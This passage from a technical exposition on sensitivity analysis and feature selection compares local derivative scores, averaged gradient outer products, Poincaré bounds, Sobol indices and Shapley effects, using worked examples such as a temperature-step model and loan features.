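The advantage of x₂ in the example comes largely from squaring the errors. If the analyst measured the average absolute error instead, the best prediction would be the median, and the two features would be nearly tied. Omitting x₂ would produce an error of 0.46, compared with 0.43 for omitting x₁.

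For some purposes, though, even squared error gives rare cases too little weight. *The Risk Shadow of Principal Component Analysis* (2026) makes this argument about a method that keeps the input directions with the largest variance. The information needed to detect fraud or cancer may lie in directions with almost no variance, and people judge a detector by the cases it misses. Distortion uses the variance of the output, so it does take the model into account, but it can still understate a feature that rarely matters. If the part failed for one input in a thousand, omitting x₂ would add only 0.1 to the distortion, so the analyst would minimise distortion by keeping x₁, and the explanation would leave out the cause of every failure.

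### The range of a Taylor expansion

The second-order approximation is a Taylor expansion that stops at the second derivatives. Adding higher-order terms would not reveal the effect of x₂, because h and all its derivatives are exactly zero around the origin. Any function that is zero between −1.95 and 1.95 has the same expansion there, whether it rises by 10, falls by 1,000 or stays at zero outside that range.

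Error bounds for Taylor expansions therefore need information about the function away from the expansion point. *Gaussian mixture Taylor approximations of risk measures constrained by PDEs* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives a bound for normally distributed inputs. The average absolute error of a second-order expansion at the mean is at most √3 × K × v^(3/2), where v is the sum of the input variances and K is a bound on the third derivative over the whole input space. K can't be computed from derivatives at the mean. The bound doesn't apply to the function h, which has corners. Rounding the corners slightly would make it apply, but K would be enormous. Luo and colleagues say that accuracy depends on how much probability lies far from the expansion point, where the approximation is poor.

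To address this, they replace the normal distribution with a mixture of narrower ones, spaced along one direction, and expand the function at the centre of each. In two physical simulations, this estimated the average of the worst outcomes to within 1% with around ten solutions of the equations, while random sampling needed around 10,000 for similar accuracy. But the direction they propose is the leading eigenvector of the Hessian, rescaled for the input variances. In the two-feature example this is x₁, so every expansion point would have x₂ = 0 and the method would miss the step again.

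Local rankings can also change from one input to another because the model is curved, which is a less serious problem. Qian and Mahdi (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis methods in the biomedical sciences*, study the model X₁² + X₂X₃ + X₄, with every feature uniform between 0 and 1. When all features equal 0.1, the slope is 0.2 for X₁ and 1 for X₄. When they all equal 0.9, the slope for X₁ is 1.8 and the slope for X₄ is still 1, so the ranking reverses. Over the whole distribution the two features are almost equally important, since the variance is 0.089 for X₁² and 0.083 for X₄. Because the model is quadratic, the Hessian would fully account for the change in slope.

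### Saturation and thresholds

A feature is saturated at an input when the derivative there is near zero but a larger change in the feature would alter the output. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x) at x = 1. The slope is 0.034, so x appears to hardly matter, but reducing x to 0 lowers the output by 0.993.

Because this curve is smooth, its derivatives at x = 1 give some information about the drop. The slope alone predicts a fall of 0.034, and adding the second derivative raises the prediction to 0.118, or 12% of the true change. Recovering 95% of it would take nine derivatives. When a model built from ReLU units saturates, its derivatives may give no information about the change. *Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) uses the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1 and is constant afterwards,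 so every derivative at x = 2 is zero.

Even a well-trained network can saturate, although small gradients slow down training. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (2016) tested for saturation in Inception, an accurate image classifier, by scaling the brightness of every pixel from zero up to its actual value. For most images, the score for the predicted class had already levelled off at 20% of full brightness, so the gradient at the actual image describes a part of the curve where the score barely changes. The experiment changes all pixels together, so it shows that the network saturates along this path but not which pixels a gradient ranking would miss.

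A threshold is a point where a feature's effect starts or stops abruptly. By the definition above, x₂ is saturated both at the origin, before the step, and at x₂ = 3, after it. Thresholds also cause instability. The function max(0, x − 10) has slope 0 just below x = 10 and slope 1 just above it. A popular score multiplies the slope by the input value. According to *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (2017), this score jumps from 0 to just over 10 as x crosses the threshold, offset by a score of −10 for the constant term, although the output barely changes. Two nearly identical loan applicants on either side of such a threshold could receive very different explanations for nearly identical outputs.

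### Interactions that need two changes

Sometimes changing a feature has no effect unless another feature changes too. *Imbalanced Node Classification Beyond Homophilic Assumption* (2023) gives the example max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) at the point (1, 1). Reducing either input alone to 0 leaves the output at 0, but reducing both raises it to 1.

A loan model could approve only applicants with neither a past bankruptcy (x₁) nor a current default (x₂). For an applicant with both, the gradient and the Hessian are zero, and removing just one of the two would not lead to approval. If the four combinations are equally common, the output has variance 0.1875, and keeping either feature alone reduces the distortion to 0.125. Each feature by itself therefore explains a third of the variance, and explaining the rest requires keeping both.

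Switching features off one at a time would miss this too, as with the dark pixels of the handwritten zero. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) criticises this practice on geometric grounds. If the possible inputs form a cube, an analyst who starts at its centre and changes one input at a time never reaches the corners. All the tested points lie inside a sphere that touches the cube's faces. The sphere fills about half of the cube with three inputs but only 0.25% with ten.

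The unexplored volume matters only if the model behaves differently there. In the temperature example, f is a sum of separate terms, so moving x₂ alone across its whole range would reveal the step. Saltelli and colleagues accept the one-at-a-time approach only for models proven to be linear, but for finding influential features, it is enough to know that the features do not interact. An analyst seldom knows this about a neural network in advance.

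### Heavy-tailed inputs

In the previous cases, the function behaves differently away from the chosen input. The local score can also be wrong for a regular function if the distribution produces extreme inputs more often than a normal distribution would, as with incomes and insurance claims.

The second-order score's curvature term, ½s⁴λ², assumes normal inputs, whose squares have variance 2s⁴. For a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the squared input has variance 5s⁴, so the term becomes 1.25s⁴λ². Suppose one feature has slope 1 and no curvature, another has curvature 1 and no slope, and both have standard deviation 1. With normal inputs, omitting the first causes a distortion of 1 and omitting the second causes 0.5. With Laplace inputs, the distortions are 1 and 1.25, so the ranking reverses even though the Taylor expansion is exact in both cases.

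Heavy tails also weaken the error guarantees of methods that average derivatives over many inputs. These guarantees usually bound the squared error by a constant times the average squared slope in the discarded directions. In *Generalized bounds for active subspaces*, Teixeira Parente, Wallin and Wohlmuth (2020) show that this constant can be arbitrarily large when the inputs are independent and exponentially distributed. They derive a replacement bound, but it shrinks more slowly as the discarded slopes get smaller.

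### The same function with a narrower distribution

How strongly the temperature example counts against local measures depends on the input distribution as much as on the function. Suppose better cooling reduces the standard deviation of x₂ from 1 to 0.5. The step at |x₂| ≈ 2 is then four standard deviations from the mean instead of two. The share of inputs with |x₂| above 1.95 falls from 5.1% to about 0.01%, and the variance of h falls from 4.17 to 0.0056.

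Keeping x₁ now leaves a distortion of 0.0056 and keeping x₂ still leaves 0.50. The local choice is right, and x₁ alone explains 99% of the variance. The two features are equally important when the standard deviation of x₂ is about 0.72.

The derivatives at the origin are the same in both versions. Rescaling the Hessian for the new standard deviation doesn't help, because zero curvature remains zero when rescaled. The local score therefore selects x₁ whatever the distribution of x₂, and an analyst can't tell from the score alone whether that is a good choice.

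The example also shows that a local measure can rank inputs correctly even when the model is far from linear. IMMM-SFA's *Sensitivity Analysis*, an online guide, reports that local analysis is not considered valid for nonlinear models. This is a reasonable warning against extrapolation but too strong as a general rule, because with the better cooling, f is just as nonlinear as before and the local ranking is correct.

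### The case for ignoring distant inputs

A defender of local measures can reply that the distant region may be irrelevant to the question. An engineer who wants to know how sensor noise affects the running cost on a normal day doesn't need to know about a failure that would take a change of two standard deviations to cause. The relevant distribution is then the narrow one around today's reading, under which x₂ has no effect. Mucsányi and colleagues think it is more natural to ask what happens when a feature is absent. That is probably true for an applicant asking why a bank refused a loan, but not for an engineer setting tolerances.

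The distant region may also contain no realistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey point out that a model has no training data in such regions, so its output there is extrapolation. Using these inputs can also let a model's owner hide its behaviour. They describe an attack on SHAP and LIME. LIME fits a simple model to outputs around one input, and both methods query the model at artificial combinations of features. The attacker trains a model that discriminates between real applicants but does not discriminate on the artificial combinations, so the explanations look harmless.

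In the temperature example, the 5.1% comes from the assumption that x₂ is normal. If the engineer fitted that distribution to readings that never exceeded 1.8, the data contain no evidence about the region that determines the ranking. Qian and Mahdi warn that changing the assumed range of an input can turn an unimportant feature into an important one, and that implausible ranges bias the result.

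Local directions also work well in some demanding applications. Chen and Ghattas (2018), in *Hessian-Based Sampling for High-Dimensional Model Reduction*, simulated diffusion through a material described by 16,641 correlated normal inputs. They built a faster approximate model from inputs that varied only along the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian at the mean. With just three directions, it predicted the output of interest much more accurately than a model built from random inputs. But they tested it on only ten random inputs, which would all miss a region with a probability of 5.1% more than half the time, so the test could not rule out a step like the one in h. Chen and Ghattas caution that the Hessian at the mean may not describe how the output varies elsewhere, and they propose combining Hessians from several inputs.

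To settle most of these disputes, the analyst should decide whether the question covers the distant inputs before computing any scores, and check real records to see whether such inputs occur. In the temperature example, 58 independent readings would have a 95% chance of including at least one with |x₂| above 1.95. Running the model on the records would then show whether its output changes there. With the better cooling, a 95% chance would take about 31,000 readings. Inputs that rare contribute little to the distortion unless the change in output is enormous, and the reason to look for them is the harm a failure would do.

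## Averaging derivatives over the input distribution

A gradient describes how a model behaves only near the input where it is computed. Derivative-based global measures therefore average the gradients at many inputs drawn from the input distribution. They keep much of the speed of local measures. Their scores depend on the input distribution as well as on the model.

### The average gradient outer product

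Averaging the gradients themselves would not work, because slopes of opposite sign cancel. For (x₁ + x₂)² with standard normal inputs, the gradient is 2(x₁ + x₂) times (1, 1), which averages to zero. Multiplying each gradient g by its own transpose avoids this. The result, called an outer product, is a square table with the entry gᵢgⱼ in row i and column j. Its diagonal holds squared slopes, which cannot cancel. The average of these tables over the input distribution is the average gradient outer product (AGOP). The procedure has five steps:

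1. Draw N inputs from the input distribution.
2. Compute the gradient of the output at each input.
3. If the features have unequal variances or are correlated, multiply each gradient by Lᵀ, as for the local score.
4. Average the N outer products.
5. Compute the eigenvectors of the average and keep those with the largest eigenvalues.

The kept eigenvectors span the active subspace. Each eigenvalue is the average squared slope along its eigenvector. In the example, every entry of the AGOP is 8, so (1, 1) has eigenvalue 16 and (1, −1) has eigenvalue 0. For functions with continuous slopes, an eigenvalue of zero means the output never changes along its eigenvector, as Constantine, Eftekhari and colleagues (2016) prove in *A near-stationary subspace for ridge approximation*. The AGOP therefore correctly identifies x₁ + x₂ as the only direction needed.

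The outer product of one gradient with itself is a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue, so finding k directions takes at least k gradients. For a photograph, the full matrix would be as large as the Hessian, but it isn't necessary to build it. The 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of dot products between 1,000 gradients has the same nonzero eigenvalues and yields the same directions.

Constantine and colleagues tested how many gradients are enough on a simulation of air flowing around a wing section, in which 18 shape parameters determine the drag. They treated the AGOP from 20,000 gradients as correct. The errors of smaller samples shrank in proportion to 1/√N, so halving the error took four times as many gradients. They used the bootstrap to estimate the error without that reference, resampling the computed gradients with replacement and measuring how much the eigenvectors changed.

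The eigenvectors then served as a starting point for a search that adjusts the directions to reduce the prediction error directly. Eigenvectors from 10 gradients worked about as well as those from 20,000, and both gave a closer fit to the training data than random starting directions. On new data, the error was only slightly lower than with random starting directions.

### The Poincaré bound

The AGOP ranks directions by their slopes, whereas the aim of a selection is low distortion. The Poincaré inequality connects the two. It states that a function can't vary much unless it has slopes somewhere:

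Var(h(X)) ≤ C × E[squared length of the gradient of h]

The constant C depends on the distribution of X but not on the function h.

To apply the inequality, sort the inputs into groups that share the same values along the kept directions. Within a group only the discarded directions vary, so the variance of f is at most C times the average squared slope along them. Averaging over the groups turns the left side into the distortion. The right side becomes C times the overall average squared slope along the discarded eigenvectors, which is the sum of their eigenvalues:

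D ≤ C × (sum of the discarded eigenvalues)

Zahm and colleagues prove that, for normally distributed inputs, keeping the leading eigenvectors minimizes this sum for any given number of directions.

For standard normal inputs, C is 1, which is easiest to explain with one input. Any function with finite variance is a constant plus a sum of uncorrelated polynomials of degree 1, 2, 3 and so on, called Hermite polynomials. If the polynomial of degree k contributes v to the variance, it contributes k × v to the average squared slope. Since k is at least 1, the average squared slope is never smaller than the variance, and it equals the variance for a linear function. For a purely quadratic function it is twice the variance, which is why (x₁ + x₂)² has an eigenvalue of 16 and a variance of 8.

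A small sum of discarded eigenvalues guarantees low distortion, but a large sum does not imply high distortion. Functions that change abruptly or oscillate need high-degree polynomials to approximate them, so their slopes can greatly overestimate their variance.

### Distributions with a large or infinite constant

For some distributions no finite C exists. Suppose a feature, such as past bankruptcy, takes only the values 0 and 1. A model could be flat near 0 and near 1 but rise in between. The gradient would then be zero at every input that occurs even though the output varied, so no multiple of the average squared slope would bound the variance. C is also infinite for distributions whose tails shrink more slowly than an exponential, such as the Pareto distribution that economists use for high incomes.

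A less obvious problem is that the inequality has to hold within each group of inputs, not just over the whole distribution. Teixeira Parente and colleagues point out that earlier theory overlooked this. Their example uses two independent exponential features, each with mean 1, which could be the sizes of two insurance claims. Each feature alone has a finite constant. But if the analyst keeps only the sum of the claims, then within the group whose sum is t, the difference between the claims is equally likely to take any value from −t to t, and the constant is 2t²/π². This is about 0.2 when t is 1 and about 20 when t is 10, so no single constant covers every group.

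The remedy requires the squared length of the gradient to stay at or below a limit L. The distortion is then at most a finite constant times the sum of the discarded eigenvalues raised to the power 1/(1 + ε). The analyst chooses ε. A value near zero nearly restores the original bound but can make the constant very large. With ε = 1, the bound for the two claims is about 2.2 × √(Lλ), where λ is the discarded eigenvalue, so reducing λ by a factor of 100 lowers the bound only by a factor of 10.

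### Scores for single features

The diagonal entries of the AGOP are the average squared slopes of the individual features:

νᵢ = E[(slope for feature i)²]

Averages of derivatives over the input distribution are known in sensitivity analysis as derivative-based global sensitivity measures. In *Derivative-based Global Sensitivity Measures and Their Link with Sobol' Sensitivity Indices*, Kucherenko and Song (2016) trace these measures to a 1995 paper by Sobol' and Gershman. They describe the measures as generalising Morris's screening method, which averages the effects of finite steps from random starting points.

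If the features are independent, omitting feature i while keeping all the others leaves at most Cᵢνᵢ of the output variance unexplained, where Cᵢ is the constant for that feature's distribution. Dividing Cᵢνᵢ by the output variance gives an upper bound on the feature's total Sobol index, the share of variance that remains when every other feature is known.

| Distribution of the feature | Constant | Constant divided by variance |
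|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation σ | σ² | 1 |
| Uniform, interval of length w | w²/π² | 1.22 |
| Exponential, mean m | 4m² | 4 |
| Only the values 0 and 1 | Infinite | Infinite |

Averaging derivatives is faster than estimating the Sobol indices directly. According to Kucherenko and Song, automatic differentiation gives all the slopes at an input with at most six times the computation of running the model once. With 1,000 features and 1,000 sampled inputs, the derivative scores take about as much computation as 6,000 runs, whereas a standard estimate of the total Sobol indices takes about a million runs.

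Lamboni, Iooss and colleagues (2012) show in *Derivative-based global sensitivity measures* why the constants matter, using a simple eight-input model of a river overflowing a dyke. The river's flow rate accounts for 35% of the variance in the overflow, more than any other input, yet its raw score νᵢ is the second lowest. The flow varies over thousands of cubic metres per second, so one extra cubic metre per second has hardly any effect. Multiplying each score by its constant put the flow rate first and identified the same four leading inputs as the total Sobol indices.

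A second test, on an artificial function of 20 inputs, suggests the scores are better for screening than for ranking. For the ten inputs with almost no influence, the upper bound on the share of variance was at most 1.4%. But for one exponentially distributed input with a true share of 17%, the bound was about 800%, which is useless because no share can exceed 100%.

The ranking can also be wrong when all the constants are equal. Kucherenko and Song computed the scores for the Hartmann function, a standard test function with six uniform inputs. The second input has the second-largest total Sobol index, 0.40, but ranks fifth by derivative score.

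### Rare steep slopes

In the temperature example, x₂ affects the running cost only through a steep rise near −2 and 2, and the AGOP corrects the local score at the origin, which wrongly ranked x₁ above x₂. The AGOP's diagonal entry for x₁ is the average of x₁², which is 1. For x₂, the squared slope is 10,000 on the two ramps, which contain 1.08% of inputs, and zero elsewhere, so the entry is 0.0108 × 10,000 ≈ 108. The off-diagonal entries are zero, and an analyst who can keep only one feature would correctly choose x₂.

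The AGOP selects the right feature here, but its bound on the distortion from omitting x₂ is 108, while the true distortion is 4.17. This overstatement can lead to the wrong selection when the two features are closer in importance. If better cooling reduces the standard deviation of x₂ to 0.5, the rescaled entry for x₂ falls to about 0.14 and the AGOP correctly selects x₁. But if the standard deviation is 0.65, the entry is 4.6 for x₂ and 1 for x₁, so the AGOP selects x₂, although omitting x₂ would cause a distortion of only 0.2 and omitting x₁ would cause 0.5. The AGOP makes the wrong choice whenever the standard deviation is between about 0.57 and 0.72.

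These figures are exact averages, but an analyst has only a sample. With x₂ at its original standard deviation of 1, the probability that none of 100 sampled gradients falls on a ramp is 0.9892¹⁰⁰, or 34%, and in that case the estimated score for x₂ is exactly zero. Bootstrapping does not reveal the error, because resampling 100 zeros always produces zeros. If one gradient falls on a ramp, the estimate is 100, and if two do, it is 200.

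It takes 276 samples to have a 95% chance of getting at least one gradient on a ramp, but only 58 to have the same chance of including an input with |x₂| above 1.95, because the output stays high beyond the ramp, where the slope has returned to zero. Lamboni and colleagues report that tens to hundreds of gradients were enough to detect uninfluential inputs in previous studies. That can hold for models whose slopes are similar across most inputs, but an analyst who has not checked for steps should not rely on it.

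Making the step steeper worsens both problems. If the ramps are 0.001 wide instead of 0.1, the exact score for x₂ rises to about 10,800, although the variance from x₂ barely changes. A sample of 100 gradients then misses both ramps 99% of the time. A perfectly sharp step has zero gradient almost everywhere, so no number of sampled gradients would reveal it. The Poincaré bound doesn't apply either, because the function isn't continuous. Decision trees consist entirely of sharp steps, so their gradients are useless for selecting features.

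### Small, rapid ripples

Steep slopes can also make an unimportant feature appear essential. Consider

f = x₁ + 0.01 sin(1000x₂)

with independent standard normal inputs. The second term never moves the output by more than 0.01, but its slope swings between −10 and 10 and has an average square of 50. The AGOP therefore has entries of 1 for x₁ and 50 for x₂. An analyst who kept x₂ would lose the variance of x₁, which is 1, while keeping x₁ would lose only 0.00005. The sample size isn't to blame, since the exact AGOP makes the same choice.

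| Function of a standard normal input | Variance | Average squared slope | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½x² | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| The step near −2 and 2 | 4.17 | 108 | 26 |
| 0.01 sin(1000x) | 0.00005 | 50 | 1,000,000 |

Zahm and colleagues work out the general case for sums of sine waves. For a high-frequency wave, the average squared slope is roughly the variance multiplied by the square of the frequency. If all the waves have the same frequency, the AGOP still ranks them correctly, even when the bound is loose. If the smaller waves have high enough frequencies relative to the larger ones, the ranking reverses completely and the AGOP selects the worst possible set of features. Zahm and colleagues minimise the bound because minimising the error is much harder, but they warn that there is "no guarantee that the minimizer of the bound is close" to the best selection.

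Refining the AGOP's selection afterwards may not help. Constantine and colleagues give the example 5x₁ + sin(10πx₂), whose AGOP entries are 25 for x₁ and about 493 for x₂. (They print 526 for the second, which does not match the exact formula.) Keeping x₂, which has the larger entry, leaves a distortion of 25, while keeping x₁ leaves 0.5. However, x₂ is a local minimum of the distortion, because any slight rotation of the direction increases the error. A search that starts at x₂ and moves in small steps is likely to stay there.

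A lower bound can show that the AGOP's ranking is unreliable. For independent normal inputs, Kucherenko and Song prove that the error from omitting a feature is at least the feature's variance times the square of its average slope. In the first ripple example, the slope for x₁ is always 1, so its lower and upper bounds are both 1. The slopes for x₂ average to zero, so its contribution could lie anywhere between 0 and 50, and the bounds do not determine which feature matters more. The lower bound requires no extra gradients, but it is less useful for the temperature example, where both average slopes are zero by symmetry.

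Finite steps, as in Morris's method, can help with both ripples and thresholds. Suppose the analyst increases each feature by 0.5, divides the change in output by 0.5 and averages the squares. In the ripple example, the score for x₂ falls from 50 to less than 0.001. In the temperature example, it is about 23, still well above the 1.06 for x₁, and 7% of sampled inputs contribute to it instead of 1%. The chance that 100 samples all miss the step drops from 34% to about 0.05%. This requires an extra run of the model for every feature at every sampled input, and the analyst has to choose the step size.

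### Averaged Hessians

The local procedure used the Hessian as well as the gradient, and the Hessian can also be averaged. Chen and Ghattas, who built a fast approximation to a diffusion simulation from the Hessian at the mean input, propose two global versions. The first takes the leading eigenvectors of the average Hessian over randomly drawn inputs. In both of their simulations, this gave almost the same prediction errors as the Hessian at the mean. These models apparently curved in much the same directions everywhere, so the comparison provides little evidence about models with thresholds.

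Positive and negative curvature can cancel in the average. The function x₁³ bends upwards when x₁ is positive and downwards when it is negative. Its second derivative, 6x₁, averages to zero for a standard normal input, although the function has a variance of 15. A selection based on the averaged Hessian would therefore discard x₁. The AGOP would keep it, because its entry for x₁ is the average of the squared first derivative, 9x₁⁴, which is 27.

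An exact formula shows what the averaged Hessian leaves out. For a smooth function of one standard normal input,

Var(f) = (average slope)² + ½ × (average second derivative)² + ⅙ × (average third derivative)² + …

For x₁³, the first three terms are 9, 0 and 6, and the rest are zero. The averaged Hessian accounts only for the second term, so it gives x₁³ a score of zero, as it does any linear function.

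Chen and Ghattas's second version collects the leading eigenvectors of the Hessian at each sampled input, weights them by the square roots of their eigenvalues and extracts the main directions from the whole collection. Positive and negative curvature do not cancel if the weights use the absolute eigenvalues. For x₁³ this amounts to averaging |6x₁|, which gives about 4.8.

Thresholds are also difficult because the second derivative of the step function is zero except at the corners of the ramps, where random samples would almost never fall. For standard normal inputs, though, the averaged Hessian also equals the average of f(X)(XXᵀ − I), where I is the identity matrix. Computing this needs only the model's outputs, including those beyond the ramps. In the temperature example it gives 1 for x₁ and 2.2 for x₂, and almost the same values if the step is perfectly sharp.

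### Likelihood-informed subspaces

Averaging a Hessian that is never negative eliminates the cancellation. Cui, Martin and colleagues (2014) use this approach in *Likelihood-informed dimension reduction for nonlinear inverse problems*. Solving an inverse problem means inferring which inputs could have produced a set of measurements. For example, a researcher might use noisy readings from an aquifer to estimate how permeable the ground is at thousands of points. The prior distribution describes what the researcher believes about the inputs before seeing the measurements, and the posterior combines those beliefs with the data.

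The measurements usually pin down only a few directions in the input space. At a given input, Cui and colleagues score a direction u by the ratio

uᵀHu / uᵀΓ⁻¹u

where Γ is the covariance matrix of the prior and H is the Gauss-Newton matrix for the mismatch between predicted and actual measurements. The numerator is large if moving along u would noticeably change the predictions relative to the noise. The denominator is large if the prior already restricts movement along u. At a ratio of 1 the data and the prior are equally informative.

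This criterion is local, and for a nonlinear model the leading directions differ from one input to another. Cui and colleagues therefore average the Gauss-Newton matrices, rescaled by the prior covariance, over samples from the posterior. They keep the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues exceed a threshold, which is typically below 1. These eigenvectors span what they call the global likelihood-informed subspace. They let the inputs follow the prior outside this subspace.

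The Gauss-Newton matrix contains only products of first derivatives, so the method in effect computes an AGOP for several outputs at once, weighting each output by the precision of its measurement. For a single measurement of x₁³ with noise of variance 1, the averaged matrix again contains the average of 9x₁⁴, this time over the posterior. The choice of distribution matters because a direction that has a large effect across the whole prior may have little effect among the inputs that fit the data. The method needs posterior samples to find the subspace that would make sampling easier, so Cui and colleagues build the subspace adaptively as sampling proceeds.

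### Nonlinear combinations of inputs

Some simple functions have no small set of important directions. For example, the sum of the squares of forty standard normal features depends on only one number, the squared distance from the origin, but its AGOP is 4 times the identity matrix. Every direction therefore has the same eigenvalue, and any single direction explains only one fortieth of the variance.

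Pasco and Nouy (2026), in *Gradient-based collective and structured nonlinear dimension reduction with quadratic surrogates*, study how to find such nonlinear combinations, building on an extension of the Poincaré bound. For a fixed direction, the bound depends on the part of the gradient of f perpendicular to that direction. The extension replaces the fixed direction with the gradient of the nonlinear combination g at each input. If f and g are both the squared distance, their gradients are always parallel and the bound is zero.

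Minimising this bound directly is hard because it is not convex, so a search can stop at a poor solution. Earlier work replaced it with a quadratic surrogate that reverses the roles of the two gradients. The surrogate measures the part of the gradient of g that is perpendicular to the gradient of f, weighted by the squared length of the gradient of f. If g is a weighted sum of fixed functions, such as products of features, an eigenvalue calculation finds the weights that minimise the surrogate.

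Pasco and Nouy extend the surrogate to a family of functions that must share the same combinations, such as the different outputs of one simulation. At each input, they average the gradient outer products over the family and take the leading eigenvectors. They then look for combinations whose gradients lie as close as possible to the span of these eigenvectors.

Pasco and Nouy prove that a small surrogate value guarantees a nearly minimal bound, but the guarantee can be weak. For two quadratic combinations, it involves the fifth root of the surrogate, so reducing the surrogate by a factor of 100,000 improves the guarantee only tenfold. The method also needs gradients for several members of the family at every sampled input, which Pasco and Nouy consider its main limitation. With 1,000 inputs and 100 functions, it needs 100,000 gradients.

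## Measuring distortion by resampling the omitted features

Averaged derivatives only bound the distortion, and the bound can be many times too high. An analyst who can afford more runs of the model can estimate the distortion itself:

1. Draw an input from the input distribution.
2. Make a second input with the same values for the selected features and fresh random values for the others.
3. Run the model on both inputs and take half the squared difference between the outputs.
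4. Repeat this N times and average the results.

The two outputs come from inputs drawn independently from the same group, those that share the selected values. Half the expected squared difference between the outputs is therefore the output's variance within that group, and averaging this variance over many inputs gives the distortion. For (x₁ + x₂)² with x₁ kept, the variance within a group is 4x₁² + 2. Since x₁² averages 1, the estimate converges to 6, the value calculated earlier.

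This method needs neither derivatives nor a predictor g, so it works for decision trees and for features that take only two values, such as past bankruptcy. Steep slopes don't inflate the result. In the temperature example, where x₂ affects the running cost only beyond about ±2, keeping x₁ alone leaves a distortion of 4.17, while the AGOP's bound is 108. With 100 pairs, the estimate has a standard error of about 1.4. The chance that all 200 values of x₂ in those pairs miss the step is about 3 in 100,000, while the chance that 100 gradients all miss it is 34%.

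### Correlated features

If the features are correlated, the fresh values in step 2 have to come from the conditional distribution, the distribution of the omitted features among inputs that share the selected values. Suppose a model adds an applicant's income and savings, both rescaled to variance 1, and their correlation is 0.9. Income predicts savings fairly well, so keeping income alone leaves a distortion of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. Drawing savings from the whole population instead gives an estimate of 1, about five times the correct value, because the sample then includes many high earners with implausibly low savings.

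Conditional draws are easy if the features follow a joint normal distribution, because the conditional distribution then has a known formula. With real records, the analyst can take the omitted values from applicants whose selected values are similar. This gets harder as more features are selected, since few applicants match on ten features at once. Monteiro, Morio and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation*, report that earlier methods for correlated inputs in the study of rare failures typically handle fewer than ten inputs.

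### First-order and total Sobol indices

Sobol indices express distortion as a share of the output variance, one feature at a time. The first-order index is the share explained by knowing feature i alone:

Sᵢ = Var(E[f(X) | Xᵢ]) / Var(f(X)) = 1 − D(Xᵢ) / Var(f(X))

The total index is the share that remains when every feature except i is known:

Tᵢ = D(all features except Xᵢ) / Var(f(X))

The difference between them comes from interactions. If the features are independent, any function with finite variance splits in exactly one way into a constant, a term for each feature, a term for each pair, and so on, with all the terms uncorrelated. For example,

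(x₁ + x₂)² = 2 + (x₁² − 1) + (x₂² − 1) + 2x₁x₂

The three variable terms have variances 2, 2 and 4, which add up to the total of 8. The first-order index of x₁ counts only its own term, giving 2/8 = 0.25. The total index also counts the interaction, giving 6/8 = 0.75.

The temperature example has no interactions, so its first-order and total indices are equal. The output variance is 0.5 + 4.17 = 4.67, which gives indices of 0.11 for x₁ and 0.89 for x₂. The indices rank the features correctly and, unlike the derivative scores, also give the correct size of each effect.

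A feature with a total index near zero can safely be left out, so the total index suits screening. Neither index is reliable for choosing a set, however. Consider

f = x₁x₂ + x₃x₄ + 0.3x₁ + 0.3x₃

with independent standard normal features. Both indices rank x₁ and x₃ highest, but together these explain only 8% of the variance, because each needs its partner. Keeping x₁ and x₂ explains 50%. To compare sets, the analyst has to estimate the distortion of each set.

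### Shapley effects

Shapley effects divide the whole output variance among the features by adapting a rule from game theory for sharing a team's winnings. As the features are revealed one at a time, each is credited with the extra variance it explains. A feature's Shapley effect is its average credit over all possible orders, divided by the output variance.

For (x₁ + x₂)², revealing x₁ first explains 2 of the total variance of 8, and revealing it second explains 6. The average is 4, so the Shapley effect of x₁ is 0.5. When the features are independent, this averaging splits each interaction equally among the features involved.

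| Function and feature | First-order index | Shapley effect | Total index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature example, x₁ | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Temperature example, x₂ | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| (x₁ + x₂)², either feature | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| x₁x₂, either feature | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

Correlation is the main reason to use Shapley effects. Monteiro and colleagues explain that when features are correlated, the split into uncorrelated terms is no longer unique, so Sobol indices can't be read as shares of the variance. Shapley effects are still nonnegative and sum to 1, but they can credit a feature that the model doesn't use. If the output is just x₁, and x₂ has a correlation of 0.9 with x₁, then x₂ gets 0.81 when revealed first and 0 when revealed second, so its Shapley effect is about 0.41. A lender who cited x₂ as a reason for refusing a loan would be citing a feature the model never used.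 SHAP applies the same averaging to a single prediction.

All of these indices measure variance, so they give little weight to rare failures. Engineers who care about failures can replace the output with 1 when the system fails and 0 when it does not. In the version of the temperature example where one input in a thousand causes a failure, x₁ accounts for most of the variance in the running cost, but x₂ accounts for all of the variance in this new output. Finding enough failures is difficult, since ordinary sampling needs about 100,000 runs to estimate a probability of one in a thousand to within 10%. Monteiro and colleagues therefore use a more efficient method to collect a sample of failing inputs. They then calculate the Shapley effects by comparing the distribution of features in that sample with the distribution over all inputs, which takes no further runs of the model.

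### The number of model runs

Estimating the distortion of one selection takes 2N runs. A standard method due to Jansen reuses outputs to estimate the first-order and total indices of all d features with N(d + 2) runs. The analyst draws two tables, A and B, each with N inputs. For each feature i, the analyst makes a third table by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B. Inputs in the same row of A and the third table differ only in feature i, so half the mean squared difference between their outputs estimates the numerator of the total index. Inputs in the same row of B and the third table share only feature i, so comparing their outputs gives an estimate of the distortion from keeping that feature alone.

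Computing Shapley effects exactly requires the distortion of every subset of features, and forty features have about a trillion subsets. In practice, analysts average each feature's contribution over a random sample of feature orderings.

Greedy selection starts with no features and repeatedly adds the one that reduces the distortion most. To choose four features out of thirty, it tests 114 sets, while an exhaustive search tests 27,405. In the example with x₁x₂ and x₃x₄, greedy selection starts with x₁ or x₃, which are tied, and then adds its partner, so it finds one of the two best pairs.

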